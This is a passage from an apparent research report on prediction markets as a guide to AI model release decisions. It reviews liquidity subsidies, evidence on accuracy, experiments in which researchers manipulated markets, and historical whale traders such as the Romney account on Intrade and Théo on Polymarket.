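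Even with this subsidy, a rival could push the price from $0.04 to $0.10 by staking about $19,000, with an expected loss of $7,500. Holding it there for a week would cost more if informed traders kept selling, so the market's resistance to manipulation depends on whether such traders participate.

*Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) explains why *b* is hard to choose in advance. If it is too small, tiny trades move the price a lot, and if it is too large, the price barely moves and the sponsor risks a large loss. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) treats automated market makers as a tool for thin markets, to be replaced by order books once there is enough trading. Kalshi and Polymarket already use order books, so a sponsor there would usually pay people to post offers.

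### Why traders stay away from serious questions

Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) that a lack of demand, more than regulation, keeps prediction markets small. Savers put their pensions in stocks and bonds because these tend to grow in value. In a prediction market, one trader's gain is another's loss, and after fees the traders as a group lose money.

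Gamblers accept that, but they like quick results. In March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, compared with £227,421 on a minor match in Naples that was already under way.

That leaves professionals who trade because they think they know more than others. Without savers or gamblers in the market, they mostly trade with each other, and each has to wonder why the other side wants the bet. Chen and Pennock add that traders who post an offer in a thin market reveal what they know, with little chance that anyone will accept the offer.

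The potential profits are also small. In Whitaker and Mazlish's example, a contract costs $0.50 and a trader thinks it is worth $0.60, but $100 of buying raises the price to $0.60. If the price rises evenly, the trader expects to make about $9, before counting the time spent on research and the extra tax form.

Long waits for settlement distort prices as well as putting traders off. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) found that prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement but overstated the chance of unlikely events further ahead. Le found a similar pattern on Kalshi, which was especially strong in politics. For political contracts more than a month from settlement, Le's main correction would turn a price of $0.10 into a chance of about 2%. If a cyberattack contract behaved the same way, a rule that delayed releases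 at $0.10 would be far stricter than intended.

Hanania points out in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige* that the boom in prediction markets since 2024 has disproved part of Whitaker and Mazlish's argument. Trading grew rapidly once the US government relaxed its approach, but most of the growth came from bets that settle quickly. The cyberattack contract drafted earlier would have little appeal for these new traders. It could take more than a year to settle, it requires knowledge of both AI and computer security, and outsiders would fear they were betting against the company's own staff.

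### Where the money goes

Dan Schwarz, who wrote the Asterisk essay, tried to find out how much of the boom had reached useful questions. He started with about 194,000 markets that Kalshi and Polymarket ran between January 2024 and 8 March 2026. He removed those on sport, cryptocurrency, share prices, weather, entertainment and similar subjects, which left 13,500. He then used his company's AI tools to sort these by the kind of benefit they might offer, adjusting the criteria until he was satisfied with the results, and kept 6,797. Another researcher might have chosen different markets, particularly since Schwarz excluded election betting as not useful.

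The table gives his figures for four of the five categories. Volume means the total amount traded.

| Purpose | Markets | Total volume | Median volume per market |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitoring risks, such as wars and bank failures | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | $82,000 |
| Forecasting policy, such as tariffs | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $30,000 in 2025 |
| Interpreting news, mostly through interest rates | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | $13,000 in late 2025 |
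| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | $44,200 |

The fifth category was new information that nobody else was producing, and Schwarz's main example was AI. He counted a few dozen markets on which company would have the best model, with $25 million in volume. By DeFi Rate's count, Polymarket's December 2025 contract alone drew more than that, so Schwarz and DeFi Rate must have measured volume or selected markets differently. How volume is measured can make a large difference. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports $61 billion in volume on Polymarket's first trading system, but only $28.6 billion after removing records added by the exchange's own routing.

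The median for risk monitoring looks healthy in these figures, but subjects differ widely. Wars attract traders because they are already in the news. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it listed weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which public health experts might have wanted, but the contracts averaged $8,000 each. One contract, on whether Germany would report more than 35,000 cases, traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and settled as Yes. A single miss at 3% proves little, but Schwarz reports several large misses. He also found no hospital system or health agency that had adopted the forecasts.

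A new AI model might cause the same problem. Few people would trade the contract before an incident, and by the time many did, the company would already have made its decision. Schwarz found evidence that public markets help people follow a risk once it is in the news, but none that they detect risks earlier.

### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

Schwarz compared prices with outcomes at 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, those with more volume were more accurate. Among shorter markets he found no statistically significant relationship. The cyberattack contract would last at least 90 days, so the result for longer markets supports paying for more trading. It doesn't show that trading caused the accuracy, since popular questions may be easier to forecast. Accuracy also didn't improve steadily as volume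 grew, and in the useful markets it stopped improving in early 2025. Schwarz now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with prediction markets, so he has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in markets.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses trading records that Kalshi supplied to compare the exchange's prices with poll-based forecasts of the 2024 US election. Kalshi had better Brier scores than the leading poll-based models in the national race, in all seven battleground states and across 19 Senate races. But in 24 contracts on individual House districts, which drew less than $250,000 in total, Kalshi scored 0.241 against 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model (lower is better). A forecast of 50% for every district would have scored 0.25. These contracts also had little time to trade, because Kalshi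 opened them only six days before the vote.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 election. Of the three exchanges studied, the smallest, PredictIt, was the most accurate and the largest, Polymarket, was the least. But the study counted how often the price favored the actual outcome, so a correct forecast of 51% earned as much credit as one of 99%. Crane and Strumpf used Brier scores for the national race and ranked PredictIt below both Kalshi and Polymarket.

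The most careful evidence that liquidity doesn't improve prediction markets comes from an older study, Tetlock's *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008). Tetlock recorded prices and offers on the exchange TradeSports about every half hour from 2003 to 2006. He measured liquidity by the gap between the best buying and selling offers, the amount on offer, and the volume traded. Liquid contracts were no better calibrated than illiquid ones. Their prices also tended to stay closer to 50%, which made them less informative about what would happen.

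Tetlock used trading in unrelated events to test whether liquidity itself was responsible. A busy evening of basketball might bring in people who also traded baseball contracts, without revealing anything about the baseball games. Increases in liquidity that he could attribute to such trading usually made prices less informative, especially in contracts on stock indexes.

His explanation was that some traders leave offers standing without realising that others know more. When news arrives, better-informed traders accept those offers at the old price, and the price changes only after the offers run out. This liquidity makes a market hard to manipulate, but it also slows honest corrections.

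These results have limited bearing on a contract about AI harm. Tetlock studied sports and financial contracts that settled within a day, so traders didn't have to commit money for months. He also excluded markets with less than $100 of trading or a gap of more than ten percentage points between buy and sell offers. An AI incident contract could easily fail to meet these criteria.

More recent data also suggest that who is trading matters. Qin and Yang found that Polymarket contracts with wider gaps between buy and sell offers had smaller forecast errors, possibly because specialists dominate obscure subjects. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices in large trades were even more compressed towards 50% than prices in small ones, although the result was not robust on Polymarket. A release committee would therefore learn more from the cost of moving the price by five cents and from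 what the main traders know than from total volume.

### Paying for a better market

Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* accepts that useful AI markets won't appear by themselves. It proposes that AI companies, large technology firms and charities pay for them. Its main examples are contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations, which government statistics could settle, and contracts on AI capabilities. Students choosing a career and officials planning retraining could use the prices.

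The essay describes thin trading as a coordination problem. Traders stay away because they can't buy or sell without moving the price, and the price remains poor because they stay away. A sponsor could break this cycle by offering to both buy and sell with its own money, at the risk of losses, or by paying other people to post offers close to the current price. If enough traders came, the payments might eventually no longer be needed.

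Whitaker and Mazlish doubted that many sponsors would subsidize markets, because anyone can read a public price for free and because a subsidy has to reward a whole crowd when one good team of forecasters might be accurate enough. Free access is less of a problem for release decisions, because a single company or agency could gain enough from a better decision to justify funding the market by itself. The expense of rewarding a crowd is harder to justify, since a company could spend the same $50,000 on five $10,000 investigations and read the full reports.

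Empiricrafting leaves open how large the subsidy would have to be and suggests experiments to find out. An AI company that funded a market on its own model could keep the subsidy small, which would give outsiders little reason to investigate and make the price cheap to move. A government agency would be a safer sponsor for that market, provided the company couldn't influence the budget.

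## Experiments in which researchers manipulated markets

Manipulators do less harm when other traders push the price back. Economists have tested this by planting manipulators in laboratory markets and by making deliberately uninformed trades in real ones. The effect disappeared within hours in some experiments, but in others it lasted for months or left the price with no information.

### The argument that manipulators help

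Hanson and Oprea (2009) argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. A manipulator who pays $0.10 for a contract worth $0.04 gives the seller an expected profit of $0.06. The manipulator's losses therefore pay other people to find out what the contract is worth, much as a sponsor's subsidy does.

Hanson and Oprea adapted a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, informed traders know what an asset is worth, while others buy and sell for unrelated reasons, which economists call noise. A dealer sees only the total of all orders and sets the price accordingly. Let *σᵥ* be the standard deviation of the asset's value before trading, and *σᵤ* the standard deviation of the noise orders. If *n* traders have learned the value, each expects to earn

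*σᵥσᵤ* / ((*n* + 1)√*n*)

and the price removes a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of the original variance. The amount of noise affects the traders' profits but not the accuracy of the price, because informed traders respond to more noise by trading more. Higher profits can then attract more informed traders, and they do make the price more accurate.

Suppose an investigation costs $10,000, *σᵥ* is $0.10 and *σᵤ* is 160,000 contracts. A single informed trader would earn $8,000 before that cost, so nobody investigates and the price contains no new information. If unpredictable manipulators raise *σᵤ* to 600,000 contracts, two investigators can earn about $14,100 each. A third would reduce everyone's earnings to about $8,700, which is less than the investigation costs, so only two investigate. The price then explains two-thirds of the variance in the contract's value.

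In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator wants the price close to a target that the other traders don't know. The average target doesn't affect the price, because the other traders correct for the manipulation they expect. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate, because it increases the reward for being informed.

This works only if a trader can profit from correcting the price. The trader has to know that the price is wrong, but the best evidence about an unreleased model may be available only inside the company. The trader also needs enough money. Informed traders in Kyle's model are indifferent to risk and have unlimited cash, whereas real analysts have limited cash and may not want to tie it up until settlement. Finally, the price has to recover before the release committee meets.

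Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* counts manipulators as noise because their trades aren't correlated with information about the asset's value. An AI company might not meet this further condition. The worse its private test results, the more it would need a low price to get its launch approved, so it might sell most heavily when the danger was greatest. Other traders could treat heavy selling as a warning, but only if they knew who was selling.

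The profit from trading against a manipulator can also disappear in a conditional market, where the exchange cancels all trades if the company doesn't take the specified action. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that trades in a cancelled market cost nothing. A rival could raise the price of a contract on "a serious attack, if the model is released" until the company called off the launch, and then get its money back. The traders who had correctly sold to the rival would earn nothing. A company that pushed the price down to get its model released would still risk a loss, because those trades would stand.

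### Laboratory markets with manipulators

Hanson's post cites two laboratory experiments to support the theory. In the first, published in 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a bonus that rose with the median price of an asset. Prices were no less accurate than in markets without the bonus. The other traders knew manipulators were present and compensated by changing the prices at which they would accept an offer.

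In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers to an experimental market. The observers had no information of their own and had to forecast an asset's value from its price. Prices reflected only part of what the traders knew but still improved the observers' forecasts significantly. The researchers then gave some traders a stake in what the observers forecast. These traders tried to move the price, but the forecasts did not become less accurate.

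Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, reached the opposite conclusion, although Porter had worked on both earlier experiments. They found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading people could destroy a market's usefulness. In their experiment, forecasters watched the trading and then made costly investments. Without manipulators, prices were imperfect but improved the forecasts. With manipulators, according to Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, prices contained no information, and inexperienced participants' forecasts were negatively correlated with the truth, so those participants would have done better to ignore the market.

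In 2012, Lian Jian and Rahul Sami studied a different kind of deception, bluffing, in which a trader makes a misleading trade to profit from other traders' mistakes later in the same market. Theory predicted more bluffing when traders held pieces of information that were most useful in combination, but Jian and Sami found no support for this. They did find that markets were more accurate when people traded in a fixed order than when anyone could trade at any time. These results have little bearing on a rival who is willing to lose money to delay a launch, because a bluffer has to make money from the market.

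### Managers who distrusted the price

Even an accurate price is useless if decision-makers don't believe it. The blog post *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend* agrees with Hanson and Oprea about the long run, but notes that the possibility of manipulation puts "an implied asterisk" next to every price.

Choo and colleagues measured the harm from that suspicion in 196 short markets with students at the University of Exeter. Each session had eight traders and four managers. In every round, one of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. If it was X, for example, half the traders learned that it wasn't Y, and the other half learned that it wasn't Z. Nobody could work out the answer alone, but the two clues together revealed it. For two minutes, the traders bought and sold contracts for each of the three states, which paid 10 points if that state was true.

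The managers saw only the prices of completed trades, then voted for one of three policies or the status quo. Each manager earned 400 points if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it did not, and earned 100 under the status quo. A policy was therefore worth choosing only if the managers were at least 62.5% sure it was right.

In 112 of the markets, two of the eight traders were manipulators. They earned 1,000 points if the managers chose the policy for the state that the manipulators knew was false. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether a round included manipulators. In the other half, the honest traders and the managers knew only that a round had a 50% chance of including them.

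Suppose Y is true and the manipulators' group has learned that X is false. If everyone trades honestly, Y should be the most expensive contract, because all eight traders think it might pay, while only four think X might and four think Z might. If the manipulators buy X instead, it attracts as many buyers as Y. The four traders who know only that Z is false can't tell which price is genuine. The two honest traders in the manipulators' group can work out the answer, but they have no more buying power than the manipulators.

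The table shows how often the highest price identified the true state, and how the managers voted.

| Manipulators | Everyone knew? | Highest price was right | Votes with the market | Votes against it | Status quo votes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Absent | Yes | 93% | 89% | 8% | 2% |
| Absent | No | 95% | 76% | 11% | 13% |
| Present | Yes | 75% | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Present | No | 68% | 58% | 21% | 21% |

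The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone, since there were no manipulators and the prices were as informative as in the first row. If a manager's vote had decided the policy, a manager who always followed the highest price would have averaged 374 points, while the managers' actual votes would have averaged 237.

When manipulators were present, following the highest price would still have earned more than the status quo on average, though it would not have done so in five of the 14 sessions. The managers' actual votes were worth less than the 100 points they could have had by ignoring the market. They could have used the gap between the two highest prices as a guide. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it was right in 25 of 28 markets with manipulators.

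Manipulation was also profitable. The managers chose the manipulators' policy in about one market in five. The manipulators averaged more than 600 points, compared with the 250 they would have received if they had not traded and the managers had chosen correctly.

In the sessions where nobody could be sure about manipulators, always following the highest price would have earned an average of 242 points, far more than the managers earned using their own judgement. This supports making the price binding rather than advisory. However, the manipulators had to fool four people who were free to ignore the price, and they might have traded more aggressively if the price alone had determined the decision.

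A 2020 experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, which Choo and colleagues summarise, also found that people trusted markets too little. When some participants had a motive to mislead, markets combined information better than group discussions did, but both participants and outside observers trusted the groups more. A release committee might likewise prefer a meeting of experts to a market price, even if the price had been more accurate in the past.

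### Why the laboratory results differ

In the 2006 experiment, the honest traders could correct for manipulation because they knew which way the manipulators wanted to push a single price. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, traders sometimes knew that manipulators were present, but not which of the three contracts they were inflating. A market on a model's release would resemble the second experiment, because the company and its rivals would push the price in opposite directions and outsiders would not know who was pushing harder.

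The experiments also gave manipulators different resources and motives. Deck and colleagues' manipulators had plenty of money. In the Exeter markets, a trader's cash and contracts were worth about 250 points at settlement, so manipulators could lose about that much for a chance to gain 1,000, or four times as much. An AI company's interest in a launch would probably exceed the money in an incident market by a much larger ratio.

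Honest traders in the Exeter markets also had little opportunity to counter the manipulation. They had two minutes and a fixed amount of cash, and they couldn't sell contracts they didn't own. Nobody could enter the market with new money after noticing a strange price. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on such entrants, so a public market, which they could join, might resist manipulation better.

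### Trades at the racetrack and in Iowa

In field experiments, people outside the study can respond to the manipulation. Colin Camerer published an early example in 1998, using bets on horse races. Racetracks pool the money bet on all the horses and calculate the odds from each horse's share, so a large bet changes the odds immediately. Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. Cancelling removed the direct effect of his money, so any remaining change would have come from other bettors copying him. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the effect appeared to vanish within about 20 minutes. They suggest that racetrack bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be, because similar races happen all the time. Traders in a market on AI disasters would not have similar past events to learn from.

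*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes a test on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US presidential campaign. The exchange ran two linked markets, one on who would win the popular vote and one on each candidate's share of it. About 1,000 people traded, and none could invest more than $500. One of the researchers made 11 planned trades, roughly ten days apart, and used the last digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which side to back. The trades cost $3,116 in total, about 2% of all trading in the two markets.

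The researcher's trades were large for the time. A typical trade of $240 in the market on the winner equaled 28% of that market's average daily volume. The researcher also traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and it was hard to check whether there was any real news.

On average, the trades moved prices by 4% in the intended direction within half an hour. Other traders reversed half of that change within two hours and all of it within twelve. When the researcher traded in only one of the markets, the price in the other barely moved, which suggests that traders did not think the price change reflected news.

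The effect lasted longer in some cases. When the researcher traded in both markets, as somebody with real information probably would, prices took about a day to return to normal. Trades in the second half of the campaign moved prices by 8% at first, and that effect also lasted about a day, even though the markets had grown by then. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that the newer traders may have been less experienced.

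With only 11 trades, these differences could be due to chance. The experiment also involved one of the world's most closely followed events, and anyone could compare the price with new polls.

### Small pushes in 817 markets

A 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had little visible effect on prices beyond a short transition. Rasooly and Rozzi challenged this view with a much larger experiment on Manifold, a play-money site. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they selected 817 markets, including 103 about AI, the most common subject. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought Yes in the first group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought No in the second until it fell by five points, and did not trade in the third. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

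The trades opened a 10-point gap between the Yes and No groups. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had closed less than half of the gap after two months, and most of that correction happened in the first week.

How long a manipulation's effect lasts matters for a release rule based on a contract's average price over a week. Averaging would have worked well in Iowa, where the effect disappeared within a day and so could have moved a weekly average by at most a seventh of its initial size. On Manifold, a single trade would have kept at least three-quarters of its effect all week.

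Rasooly and Rozzi offer an explanation based on a model in which traders disagree about the probability and have limited money, so each one corrects the price only a little. In their simulations, 11 traders eventually reverse 40% of a five-point push to the price, and 61 traders reverse 82%. Traders reverse less of the push if they revise their own opinions towards the market price, and none of it if they adopt the price as their opinion.

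The real markets broadly fitted this pattern. The table gives the gap after one week, in percentage points, for markets with different characteristics.

| Characteristic | Less active or no outside forecast | More active or outside forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Number of traders | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Number of comments | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Total trading so far | 8.1 | 6.9 |
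| Same question on Metaculus | 7.7 | 5.3 |

Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not assign these characteristics at random, so they can't be sure that more traders or an outside forecast caused the faster correction. The figures suggest that a release committee should pay more attention to how actively people are trading now than to total trading since the market opened. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders, other people had reversed only 37% of the push after a week.

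### What the Manifold sample left out

Rasooly and Rozzi kept their experiment affordable by excluding any market that would have cost more than 200 points, or $2, to move by five percentage points in either direction. The remaining markets had only 27 traders on average when the researchers intervened, so the results are weak evidence of how manipulation would affect a contract with millions of dollars staked on it.

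The limit also excluded most markets with prices close to 0% or 100%, where Manifold's pricing formula makes a five-point move very expensive or, as with lowering a price of 4%, impossible. The experiment therefore can't show how long the effect would last if someone pushed the price of an incident contract from 4% to 10%.

The experiment may understate the danger in other respects. The researchers traded only once in each market, but a real manipulator could trade again whenever the price began to recover. People who noticed several identical five-point jumps might also have become suspicious. Rasooly and Rozzi expect very large pushes to be less persistent, because traders would find the new price implausible. A move from 4% to 10% might still seem plausible, since few people have firm views about which figure is right.

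One objection is that traders don't bother to correct prices when they can't cash out their profits. In September 2024, Manifold announced markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, with a 5% fee on withdrawals. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets, moving each price by four points. They spent $1,729, about $16 per market. The gap between the two groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six days.

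Real money may have sped up the correction, but the follow-up was too small to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the gap on the sixth day was about 1.8 to 7.5 points. In markets with trades in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed 43% of the push in the redeemable markets and 51% in the play-money ones. The experiment ended early because Manifold closed its redeemable markets in February 2025.

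### A simulated whale

Nobody has run a comparable experiment in a very large market because it would cost too much. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) instead used a computer simulation with 100 well-informed traders and one whale, a trader with a large share of all the money. The whale always valued the contract ten percentage points above the expected outcome. It needed about 40% of the market's money to cause what the researchers considered a meaningful error.

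That figure sounds reassuring, but it depends on the whale's modest opinion. Smart and colleagues also derived a formula for the error once the price has settled:

error in the price = whale's share of the money × (whale's valuation − true value)

With 40% of the money and a valuation ten points too high, the whale moves the price by four points. A manipulator can trade as if it held a more extreme view, whether or not it believes that view. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 4%, and a rival trades as if the attack were certain. The formula then implies that the rival can raise the price to 10% with just over 6% of the money in the market. To lower the price from a correct 10% to 4%, a company trading as if an attack were impossible would need 60% of the money.

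The formula assumes that everyone else's estimates are right on average. The simulated traders receive a free new signal about the truth in every period. Polls provide something similar for an election, but people outside an AI company might go months without learning anything about the risk of an attack.

In the simulation, the distortions lasted longer when traders learned slowly or herded very strongly. Herding here means that traders base their own valuation on the current price. Moderate herding made little difference to the recovery. When traders relied only on the current price, it began to swing back and forth.

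Well-informed traders made more money when the whale was present, consistent with Hanson and Oprea's argument. But the simulation had a fixed set of traders, so these profits could not attract new ones. It also left out any reward for the whale outside the market, any effect of the price on the outcome, and automated market makers. A model with these features might produce a very different threshold from 40%.

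### How close the experiments come to a release decision

Choo and colleagues' experiment best matches the motives in a market used to decide whether to release or pause an AI model. A few traders gained from a bad decision, and the people making it had to judge a price without knowing who had set it. Rasooly and Rozzi's sample best matches the trading conditions, because most of its markets had few traders and no Metaculus forecast to compare with the price. The Iowa experiment is a much weaker guide, because voters, journalists and pollsters were all producing public evidence about the same question.

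Unlike the Exeter managers, a release committee would have its own test results, so the market price would add little unless it disagreed with them. Suspicion would do the most damage in those cases, because the committee would have to decide whether outsiders knew something or somebody was manipulating the market. An executive who wanted to launch could dismiss a high price as the work of a rival, and a critic could dismiss a low one as the work of the company.

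None of these experiments let a manipulator trade for weeks against people who lacked access to the main evidence, on a contract that took a year to settle. Before relying on a market, a sponsor could test part of this cheaply by copying Rasooly and Rozzi's method, making small random trades in several similar contracts and recording how long the effects lasted. This would cost almost nothing in an internal play-money market. On a public exchange, the sponsor would need permission, because the trades would be deliberate attempts to move prices without any information.

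## Large traders in real markets

Individual traders have distorted prices in election markets for minutes, hours and sometimes days. Researchers can often work out how much a trader spent and what happened to the price, but rarely why the trader did it. One trader bet millions on Mitt Romney in 2012 and lost nearly $7 million. Another bet even more on Donald Trump in 2024 and made more than $80 million. Observers suspected both of manipulation.

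### Early attacks

Party operatives openly bet on elections in New York between 1880 and 1944, and rivals often accused each other of betting to make a candidate look stronger. Rhode and Strumpf found that prices returned close to their previous level within days of these suspected attempts at manipulation. Anyone trying to move the odds had to bet against a lot of money. In 1916, people bet more than twice as much on the elections as the campaigns spent.

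The first suspected case on a modern exchange in Europe came from the 1999 Berlin state election. Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel (2004), in *Manipulation in political stock markets*, reported evidence of manipulation in two markets on that election. Newman (2010), in *Manipulation in Political Prediction Markets*, lists five suspected cases, including Berlin contracts on the FDP, a small liberal party. A party normally needs 5% of the vote to enter the city's parliament, so FDP supporters would want voters to believe the party could do so, and a higher market price might help persuade them.

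A better-recorded attack took place on the exchange TradeSports on 15 October 2004. Within a few minutes, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54% to 10%. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor had caused the fall. The price recovered in less than an hour. Rhode and Strumpf calculated that an investor who had bought the contracts back immediately would have lost more than a tenth of the money.

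The attack involved only about $20,000, but the *Wall Street Journal* and other publications covered it. A full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost $200,000. If the investor wanted publicity, it hardly mattered that the price recovered quickly.

### Intrade in 2008

Four years later, somebody repeatedly bought contracts on John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, on the Irish exchange Intrade. *Market Manipulation Muddies Election Outlook* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2008) describes the trades in the week of his first debate with Barack Obama. Buying at about 8 a.m. on Tuesday raised McCain's price from 47% to 51%. By the evening it had slipped to 48%, and more buying returned it to 51%. By 11 p.m. on Wednesday it had fallen to 43%, and a new purchase raised it to 46%. At 11 p.m. on Thursday it rose from 42% to 47%.

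Rothschild and Wolfers suspected manipulation because of the timing. A trader who wants a profit tries to buy without raising the price, and so trades when many others are active. This buyer traded during quiet hours, when a purchase moves the price most. Prices on other exchanges did not follow, and neither did the prices of Intrade's own contracts on the important states. At the start of October, Obama's implied chance of winning was 64% on Intrade and 74% on the British exchange Betfair.

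In a statement on 16 October, Intrade (2008) attributed most of the unusual trading to one "institutional" member, which had moved McCain's price up by as much as ten points and Obama's down by as much as nine. But Intrade's chief executive, John Delaney, had checked the account records and spoken to the people involved, and he was satisfied that they were acting in good faith and using the market to "manage certain risks".

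He was describing a hedge, in which a firm that would lose money elsewhere if McCain won bought McCain contracts as insurance. Delaney added that such members paid more than ordinary ones to build up a position slowly, which might explain the haste. He also had a commercial reason to defend the exchange's reputation. Talking Points Memo's *Mark to Mac* quotes CQ Politics, which gave a very different account. It reported that Intrade's investigation had revealed an investor spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to boost McCain's chances artificially.

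*Can Intrade Win After The Election?* (Zumbrun, 2008) reports that traders gave McCain a 10% chance on the day before the election. Anyone who had bought at 45% or 50% and kept the contracts lost what they had paid. The money went to the traders who had sold to them. One of those sellers wrote below Delaney's statement that he had made about $15,000 "from the big guy".

### The Romney trader

Intrade users bet more than $230 million on the 2012 presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every trade. One account lost $6.9 million backing Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate. It supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on him over two years, and a third in the last two weeks. Sethi (2013), in *The Romney Whale*, put the account's loss in those two weeks at nearly $4 million.

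The trader mostly kept Romney's price from falling rather than pushing it up in bursts. On the afternoon of election day, Intrade's order book contained offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30%, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Anyone who thought Obama's chances had improved could trade against these offers, but the price would not move until the offers ran out.

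Starting at 7:30 p.m., as Obama's price rose on Betfair, the trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold the price on Intrade. Opponents needed a little over $100,000 to clear the offers standing at 7:30, but they couldn't transfer money to the exchange quickly enough. At about 9 p.m. the trader withdrew, and Obama's price on Intrade immediately jumped to match Betfair's. About an hour later the trader returned, supporting Romney at a lower price, and the gap between the two exchanges reopened.

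Someone watching for sudden jumps would have missed this distortion, because the price was suspiciously steady. An AI company could use the same method to keep the price of an incident contract below a $0.10 threshold, by offering a large number of contracts for sale at $0.09. In 2012, people could see the distortion by comparing the price with Betfair's, but a contract on a single AI model might trade on only one exchange, leaving no second price to compare.

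Rothschild and Sethi considered three possible motives. The trader may have sincerely thought Romney was underpriced, but Romney's contract was consistently cheaper on Betfair. Betfair was harder and more expensive to use, particularly for Americans, so the price difference isn't conclusive. The trader may also have been hedging an investment in shares. In 2004, share prices had risen and fallen with Bush's chances. But when Obama did badly in the first debate of 2012, futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell slightly, so buying Romney would have been a poor hedge against a general fall in shares.

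That left manipulation for political purposes, such as encouraging donors and keeping up the campaign's morale. Rothschild and Sethi thought this was the most plausible motive but could not prove it. They concluded that the trader had kept the price modestly distorted for several days and distorted it more in the final hours. They doubted that this achieved any political goal, since people were already discussing possible manipulation on Intrade before the vote.

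The campaigns spent $2.6 billion on that election, more than ten times the amount bet on Intrade. The $7 million loss, though large for most traders, was less than 0.3% of that spending. The winnings were spread across many accounts, the most profitable of which made $867,000.

### Théo

A few days before the 2024 US election, *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that a French trader known as Théo had bet about $30 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket. His largest account, Fredi9999, had $13.8 million on Trump becoming president (Fortune, 2024), and his accounts also held bets that Trump's party would win the popular vote. On the eve of the vote, DL News put Théo's open election bets at $42 million. A Trump defeat would have cost him $26 million on the main bet alone.

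Polls showed Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, narrowly ahead, so many people thought the bets were distorting the odds. DL News' *How one trader’s $26m Trump bet exposed Polymarket’s prediction problem* blamed thin trading for letting one person skew the forecast. Smart and colleagues say the bets temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. Théo denied having any political agenda.

Before the election, some pollsters asked people who their neighbours were voting for, which may reveal support that people hide when asked about themselves. Trump did better in these polls than in ordinary ones. After he won, The Block reported that Théo had commissioned a private poll to check this result.

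Fox Business' *Election 'whale' bettor made much more on Trump win than originally thought* reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis eventually linked ten accounts to Théo and estimated the total profit at $83.5 million. That money came from traders who had bet against Trump.

The profit doesn't prove that Théo knew more than the market. If Trump's true chance had been 50%, an ignorant trader who made the same bets would have had the same profit half the time. Winning several bets adds little evidence, because a good night for Trump made all of them likely to pay. The private poll is better evidence that Théo was trying to be right rather than mislead people, but outsiders learned about it only after the election.

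### Judging a whale before settlement

While the price is moving, observers can see trades and standing offers but not the traders' motives. The table lists what observers noticed in each case and how they could have explained it.

| What observers noticed | Why it suggested manipulation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large purchases at quiet hours in 2008 | They moved the price more than necessary | A firm needed a hedge quickly |
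| Romney purchases on the more expensive exchange in 2012 | Someone seeking profit would buy where it was cheaper | Betfair was difficult for Americans to use |
| Large standing offers as results arrived in 2012 | Better-informed traders could take advantage of them | The trader stubbornly expected Romney to win |
| Tens of millions of dollars on Trump in 2024 | One person disagreed with the polls and moved the price | The trader had a private poll |

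A simple mistake can look like manipulation. Romney's price on Intrade jumped for about six minutes one morning in October 2012. Wolfers told the *Atlantic* that it might have been manipulation or "a trader with fat fingers", as quoted in International Business Times' *Massive Position On Intrade Presidential Betting Markets Causes Wild Swing*.

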